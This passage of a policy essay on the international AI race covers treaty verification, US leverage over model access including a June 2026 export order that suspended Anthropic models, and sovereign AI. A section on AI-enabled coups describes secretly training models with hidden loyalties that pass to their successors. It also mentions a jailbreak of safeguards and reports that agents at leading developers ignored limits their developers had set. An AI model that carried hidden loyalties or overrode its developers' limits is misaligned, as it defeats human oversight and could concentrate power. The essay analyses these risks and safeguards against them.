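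An agreement to slow down would also have to give each side proof that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman into why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they expose its military secrets. This is hardest for technologies that are used throughout an economy and whose civilian and military uses look alike.

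General-purpose AI has both of these features, so Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty on AI as a whole to fail. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence alone. A project to build it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips could provide further evidence. Countries could protect their secrets by keeping the computers that train the largest models separate from those that run military AI.

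Verification would not have to be perfect. In a trust dilemma, neither country wants to cheat if it expects the other to comply, so inspections only have to keep each side's confidence that the other will comply above a threshold. That threshold is one in nine with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs and two in three in the RAND example with *c* = 30. But a government that sees little danger in racing would cheat whenever it thought it could finish before anyone noticed.

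The hardest part of verification is telling a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. In 2026, companies train the models they sell with the same kinds of chips and data centres that such a project would use, and they already use those models to speed up AI research. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

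Inspectors can report a violation but cannot punish it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if winning the race would bring a decisive advantage, penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply even to small violations. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but find few detailed proposals that would be likely to work. Resuming the race is the one penalty that both countries can already impose, and the threat of it works only if they detect cheating in time.

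## What does an American lead mean for other countries and for Americans?

An American lead means that other countries get the best AI on terms that the US government and a few American companies set. The government used that power in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries, from its two strongest models. Americans lost access as well, and critics objected that officials were deciding in private which companies could regain access.

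### The case for a concentrated lead

One clear leader would mean fewer dangerous projects to watch and fewer governments to bring into an agreement. Five countries at the frontier make ten pairs of rivals, compared with one pair for two countries, and in each pair both sides have to guess what the other intends. A country far enough ahead could also slow down without anyone else's consent.

Concentration should make theft harder too. Suppose that each organisation holding a dangerous model has a 5% chance of losing it to thieves in a given year, independently of the others. With one holder the yearly risk is 5%. With five it is

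1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%,

and with ten it is 40%. Thieves need only the worst-protected copy, while a government that has one site to guard can spend heavily on it.

However, this argument is about the number of organisations, and one country can contain several. The United States has three frontier companies, each with its own staff, suppliers and data centres. To get the full benefit, Washington would have to hold them all to a very high standard or merge their work into one project, and merging it would give a few people a great deal of power. If Chinese developers keep publishing models that are several months behind, concentration will also only delay the spread of AI, not prevent it.

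Many supporters care most about which government leads in AI. In a May 2026 essay on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules and norms for AI, and that their advantage in computing power lets them do so.

### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had turned this case into a plan in October 2024. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", borrowing the title of a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making tools from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to accept the same offer than to compete. He modelled the offer on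 Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still wanted the coalition to have the most powerful AI, but warned that democratic governments could turn it on their own citizens. He added the rule that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

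In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out terms for joining the coalition. Member countries would share chips and manufacturing equipment, align their safety rules, help defend one another and reject AI-powered repression at home. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Less democratic countries could join if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would. The June principles do not include scaling quickly, and Amodei would let governments block the release of dangerous models.

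Amodei has a commercial interest in this plan, because Anthropic would be one of the coalition's main suppliers and chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors. The Decoder reports that some critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its Pentagon contract. But some of Anthropic's policies turn away customers. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) said that it had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in restricted regions such as China. Amodei also lists AI companies among the dangers, which he says is awkward for someone in his position.

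Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The present American lead is roughly seven months, about a fifth of that, so the coalition would first have to create the gap he describes.

The physicist Max Tegmark answered the 2024 version in *The Hopium Wars*. He calls the entente a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He expects developers to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, so both countries would lose if either built it. He wants each government to set safety standards for controllable AI, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and to keep AGI off the market until its developer can give a numerical guarantee of safety. The United States and China would adopt such rules to protect themselves, and could then press other countries to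 follow.

A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that the two sides disagree mainly about whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than a dictatorship that AI makes permanent. This seems right, since someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is much more likely will accept some risk of losing control to prevent it. Each plan is also weakest on the danger its author stresses less. Tegmark's rules depend on China adopting them, and Amodei's coalition depends on its members' technology staying safe.

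Other critics object to dividing the world into good and bad governments. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, calls Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" and points to America's own use of force abroad. The plan does not address whether a government that treats its citizens well will also treat its neighbours well. A country deciding whether to depend on the United States will care more about how it treats other countries than how it treats Americans. Amodei's strongest reply is that a government with AI surveillance might become impossible to remove, which would be a disaster for its citizens even if it never attacked anyone.

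### How dependence gives the leader leverage

An AI supplier can withhold chips, cloud services or access to a model. These differ in how quickly their loss harms the customer and how easily the customer can replace them.

| What the supplier withholds | What the customer loses | What it could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Future growth, since chips already installed keep working | Chinese chips, which are scarce and years behind |
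| Cloud services | Everything it runs there, at once | Another provider or its own data centre, after a difficult move |
| Access to a closed model | Every product that relies on the model, at once | Another company's model, or an open-weight one on its own computers |

Chips give the United States its most durable leverage, because no other country can yet make good substitutes in quantity. Cutting off access to models would take effect faster, but the leverage would fade sooner, because a country that lost the best American models could download a Chinese one about as capable as American models were six months earlier.

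Companies can use this leverage without government involvement. Segal warns that they could cut a weaker state off from computing power, data or models in a dispute over taxes or over what people may post online. The European Union is a large enough customer to threaten to close its market in return, but a small country is not.

Other countries also have some leverage over America. America's best chips come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines. Countries that host data centres could also seize them, which Amodei considers a real though lesser danger in undemocratic countries where American companies are building. A government that seized one could run a model already installed there, but would gain little ability to develop the next one.

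### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026, Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a smaller group.

Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that citizens of allied countries were not exempt. Because Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed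 available.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described it as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Under these controls, letting a foreigner in Chicago use a restricted technology can count as an export. A multinational company would therefore have to know the nationality of everyone whose software sent requests to the model, even when the requests came from its own automated systems.

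The government's letter did not explain the threat. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* relays reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about jailbreaks, and that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If so, barring foreigners from Fable 5 because of that jailbreak would have protected very little. A Chinese group's access to Mythos 5 would have been a much better reason, but it would not explain why the order also covered allies.

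Access returned in stages, and the Commerce Department decided each one.

| Date | Decision | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Anthropic invites testers | The US government, Britain's AISI and private organisations, to test Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals | No customers, because Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | Commerce approves a list for Mythos 5 | More than 100 American companies and institutions |
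| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Customers again, with Fable 5 returning on 1 July |

The approved list consisted of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, many of them already in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence, but companies outside the list still needed one. A German engineer at an approved American company could therefore use the model freely, while a hospital group in Germany would need a licence. The controls later ended, according to an Anthropic notice reproduced in Willison (2026), and customers regained access to Fable 5 (*Fable's Return and Fallout*).

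On 26 June OpenAI also delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It gave access only to a small group of partners, whose details it shared with officials. In both cases foreign customers' access depended on a decision in Washington, but OpenAI's customers did not lose a model they were already using.

Anthropic invited Britain's AISI to test Fable 5 before the launch, and AISI has tested other American models in the same way. This early access gives the British government information that few others have about upcoming models. It does not give British companies a right to use Fable 5, and the order of 12 June made no exception for them.

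### Sovereign AI and competing offers

Governments had begun to worry about dependence on foreign AI long before June. Chatham House describes a growing number that see it as a serious weakness and are willing to pay more, or accept less mature products, to reduce it. They often call this goal "sovereign AI", which can mean anything from training a national model to keeping data in local data centres.

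The European Union has concentrated on computing power. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These would let European developers train large models without renting from an American cloud company. The chips would still have to come mainly from American designers, so Europe would remain far from independent. But its position would improve, because losing chip supplies would hurt more slowly than losing cloud access, which could do damage overnight.

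Other middle powers are looking for one part of the industry where they can be strong. Segal names the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as well as the EU, and lists energy, data centres, chips and talent as possible strengths. A country that supplied something essential would have leverage of its own. Segal doubts that many can go further. If frontier models keep needing enormous amounts of power and money, or if AI starts to improve itself, the followers may never catch up.

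Chatham House is more hopeful. It expects higher defence spending to help smaller countries' AI companies, as Cold War contracts once helped Silicon Valley. A fall in the value of American AI companies could also shift attention from the most expensive models to cheaper, open ones. Both arguments are more about using AI than about building the most advanced models. South Korea, for example, could build an excellent military software industry that still depended on an American or Chinese model.

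The United States wants these countries as customers. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that sell complete packages abroad, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. A buyer gets a working system quickly but depends on American suppliers at every level. The Commerce Department, which runs the program, cut off foreign users of Fable 5 less than a year after the order.

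Amodei opposes treating AI as an ordinary export. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he rejects the argument that America wins by spreading its technology as widely as possible, at least when the buyer is China. His coalition would also sell AI abroad, but governments that wanted it would have to accept political conditions, including limits on surveillance. Under the export programme, they would mainly have to buy the technology.

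China's offer rests on open-weight models and institutions. In July 2026, governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. China had proposed it a year earlier, when Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal predates the American order, but an organisation that promises access to AI is easier to promote after an American cut-off. Membership does not by itself give a country chips or the weights of a better model, so its value will depend on what China shares.

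### Does withholding access help the leader?

A customer that fears losing access can switch to a rival or keep a substitute ready. Suppose an American model is worth 100 a year to a foreign company, a Chinese open-weight model is worth 90, and suddenly losing the American model would cost the company 80. If *q* is the yearly chance of a cut-off, the American model is the better choice only when

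100 − 80*q* > 90, or *q* < 12.5%.

At a 5% risk, the company stays with the American model. If the events of June raised its estimate to 20%, that model would be worth only 84 on average and the company would switch.

It could also spend 5 a year on keeping the Chinese model ready as a backup. If that cut the cost of losing access from 80 to 20, the American model would be worth

100 − 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 91.

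The company would then stay with its American supplier, but a threat to cut it off would be only a quarter as strong. The figures are invented, but they show why sales can be a poor measure of influence. American companies might keep nearly all their foreign customers after June and still have less leverage over them.

The evidence on how customers have responded is weak. Chinese open-weight models are popular abroad, but American companies use them widely too, so fear of a cut-off may not explain their popularity. Measuring the effect of the June interruption would require comparing customers who feared a cut-off with similar customers who did not. That is difficult because Anthropic responded to the order by disconnecting everyone at once. The interruption was also short, and customers could use an older Claude model or a competitor's model instead.

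Segal expects politicised control of AI companies to make foreign partners distrust American technology and adopt it more slowly. That is plausible, and the June order is the kind of event he had in mind. However, Chinese suppliers also carry political risks. The main advantage of a downloaded model over a rented one is that it cannot be switched off from Beijing, but its developer can still stop publishing new versions.

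Withholding access makes the most sense for a dangerous ability that no rival can supply, such as taking over a computer through Chrome, which Kimi K3 never managed in tests. Without the best American models, foreign attackers would have had no good Chinese replacement, but neither would foreign defenders, including allied banks and hospitals that run much of the same software as American ones. A list of approved users that includes operators of allies' critical infrastructure would keep most of the security benefit and do less political damage.

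When a cheaper Chinese model is nearly as good for ordinary uses, however, banning foreign users from American models mostly sends customers to Chinese companies. American companies then lose fees that help pay for their next models.

### Power inside the United States

The June order also gave officials power over Americans. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, told Reuters that no one knew how the government had picked the approved companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted the need for testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". An administration could use this power to reward friendly companies and punish critics, since a bank or software company without the best cyber model would be at a disadvantage. There is no evidence that the administration did this in June, but the list was private and no criteria were published,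 so outsiders could hardly have detected it.

Anthropic wants the government to have some power of this kind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that officials should be able to block a model if independent testing showed an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that made the other dangers worse. The proposal also included protections against political favouritism. The objection to the June order is therefore more about whether a government has to give reasons that a court can examine than about whether it may stop a release.

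#### When rulers no longer need people

More capable AI could remove an older limit on power. A ruler who wants to cancel an election or fire on a crowd needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out the orders, and they can refuse. Suppose that an illegal order fails if any one of the people needed refuses, and that each has a 95% chance of obeying. With 50 people the chance that all of them obey is

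0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%.

If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the chance that all five go along with it is 77%. In reality people influence one another, and a plot can survive a few refusals, but refusals are still less likely to stop a plot that needs fewer people.

Amodei calls this the danger of too few "fingers on the button". His main example is an army of drones that a handful of people could command. He adds surveillance that reads every message and works out who is disloyal, propaganda fitted to each person, and a strategic adviser he calls a "virtual Bismarck". Democracies have laws against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own citizens, but those laws were written for organisations that needed many people. For instance, it might be legal for the government to record conversations in public places across the country, but until now no agency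 could have listened to them all.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the problem in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in 2025. They describe three ways in which a small group could use AI to take power:

- A head of state could put AI systems that obey only him or her into the armed forces and the civil service.
- Someone at a developer could secretly train models to serve that person's interests. If those models helped to build their successors, the hidden loyalty could pass to later generations.
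- A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else had weaker models.

A large lead makes the last of these more dangerous. If one American company were far ahead of all others, its managers, or the officials who controlled it, would face no opponent with comparable AI. A lead over China would be safer in this respect if several American companies shared it than if a single national project held it.

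#### Safeguards

Forethought's researchers want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and outside experts to search models for hidden loyalties. They also want several bodies to share access to the most powerful systems, so that courts, legislators and rival agencies do not have worse AI than the executive.

Amodei proposes rules of a similar kind for government:

- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislation as well as to commanders, and a legal panel or the judiciary might hold an off switch.
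- The government should not use fully autonomous weapons inside the country at all.
- Agencies should no longer be able to buy Americans' personal data from private companies for mass analysis.
- Anyone facing action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the government's own.

He suggests that companies adopt stronger internal checks, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. They could also make public promises, such as not to stockpile military hardware or let one person use huge amounts of computing power without oversight. Promises and trusts are weaker than law because the company can change them.

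The rules also conflict in places. An AI that refuses unlawful orders has to judge what is lawful, and its developer decides how it judges. The Pentagon feared this kind of influence when it excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. Generals have good reason to want weapons that obey, but citizens also have good reason to want some that might refuse. Amodei suggests giving the decision to a court, which would be slower but would leave it with people the developer does not train.

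#### Reasons for doubt

Armed forces are still a long way from having AI that could carry out a coup. People still fly most drones, drive the tanks and guard the bases. As long as most soldiers are human, anyone plotting a coup needs their cooperation. Congress also pays for weapons and could refuse to buy any that one person would control.

Opponents of a coup would have AI of their own as long as several companies and agencies had models of similar quality. A plotter would also be taking a large risk by relying on AI agents that might not obey. In the summer of 2026, agents at leading American developers ignored limits those developers had set.

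These are good reasons to think a coup is unlikely soon, but the progress that the race is meant to produce would weaken some of them. Armed forces that hurry to adopt AI will replace people sooner, and more reliable AI agents would also be more useful to someone plotting a coup. The doubt about automation applies less to surveillance, which needs no robots. A government could use AI to find and intimidate its critics while leaving the army, the courts and elections formally in place.

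### One leading country or several?

Misuse is easier to prevent when one country leads, provided that it keeps its models secure. Terrorists and criminals have fewer places to steal from, and one government can require safeguards on all the leading models. If several countries lead, everyone is only as protected as the least careful country's safeguards allow, especially if that country publishes its models' weights. But people everywhere need good AI to defend themselves, and a leader that restricts access too tightly leaves them exposed.

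The comparison between a single leader and several equal powers is closer on the risk of war. Several equal powers have more chances to misread one another, while a single leader gives its rivals a reason to strike before the gap grows. A lead that other countries can tolerate is safer than either, but it depends on the leader's promises to countries that cannot enforce them.

The risk of abuse of power is greater with one leading country than with several evenly matched ones, because no other country could resist the leader or offer its customers an equally good alternative. Amodei points out that a balance between countries would not protect the people inside them. Several governments could hold one another in check while each used AI to repress its own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. That protection has to come from domestic law, and from citizens and courts having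 capable AI too.

A coalition could combine some of these advantages if its members really shared control. For example, three governments might each have to approve any use of a powerful system. If each agreed to an abusive use 10% of the time and to a justified one 90% of the time, and they decided independently, an abusive use would pass once in a thousand attempts (0.1³) and a justified one 73% of the time (0.9³). Allies would give up some speed in an emergency for much better protection against one another. Amodei's coalition of sovereign states includes no such veto, and America's allies had no vote on the order of 12 June.
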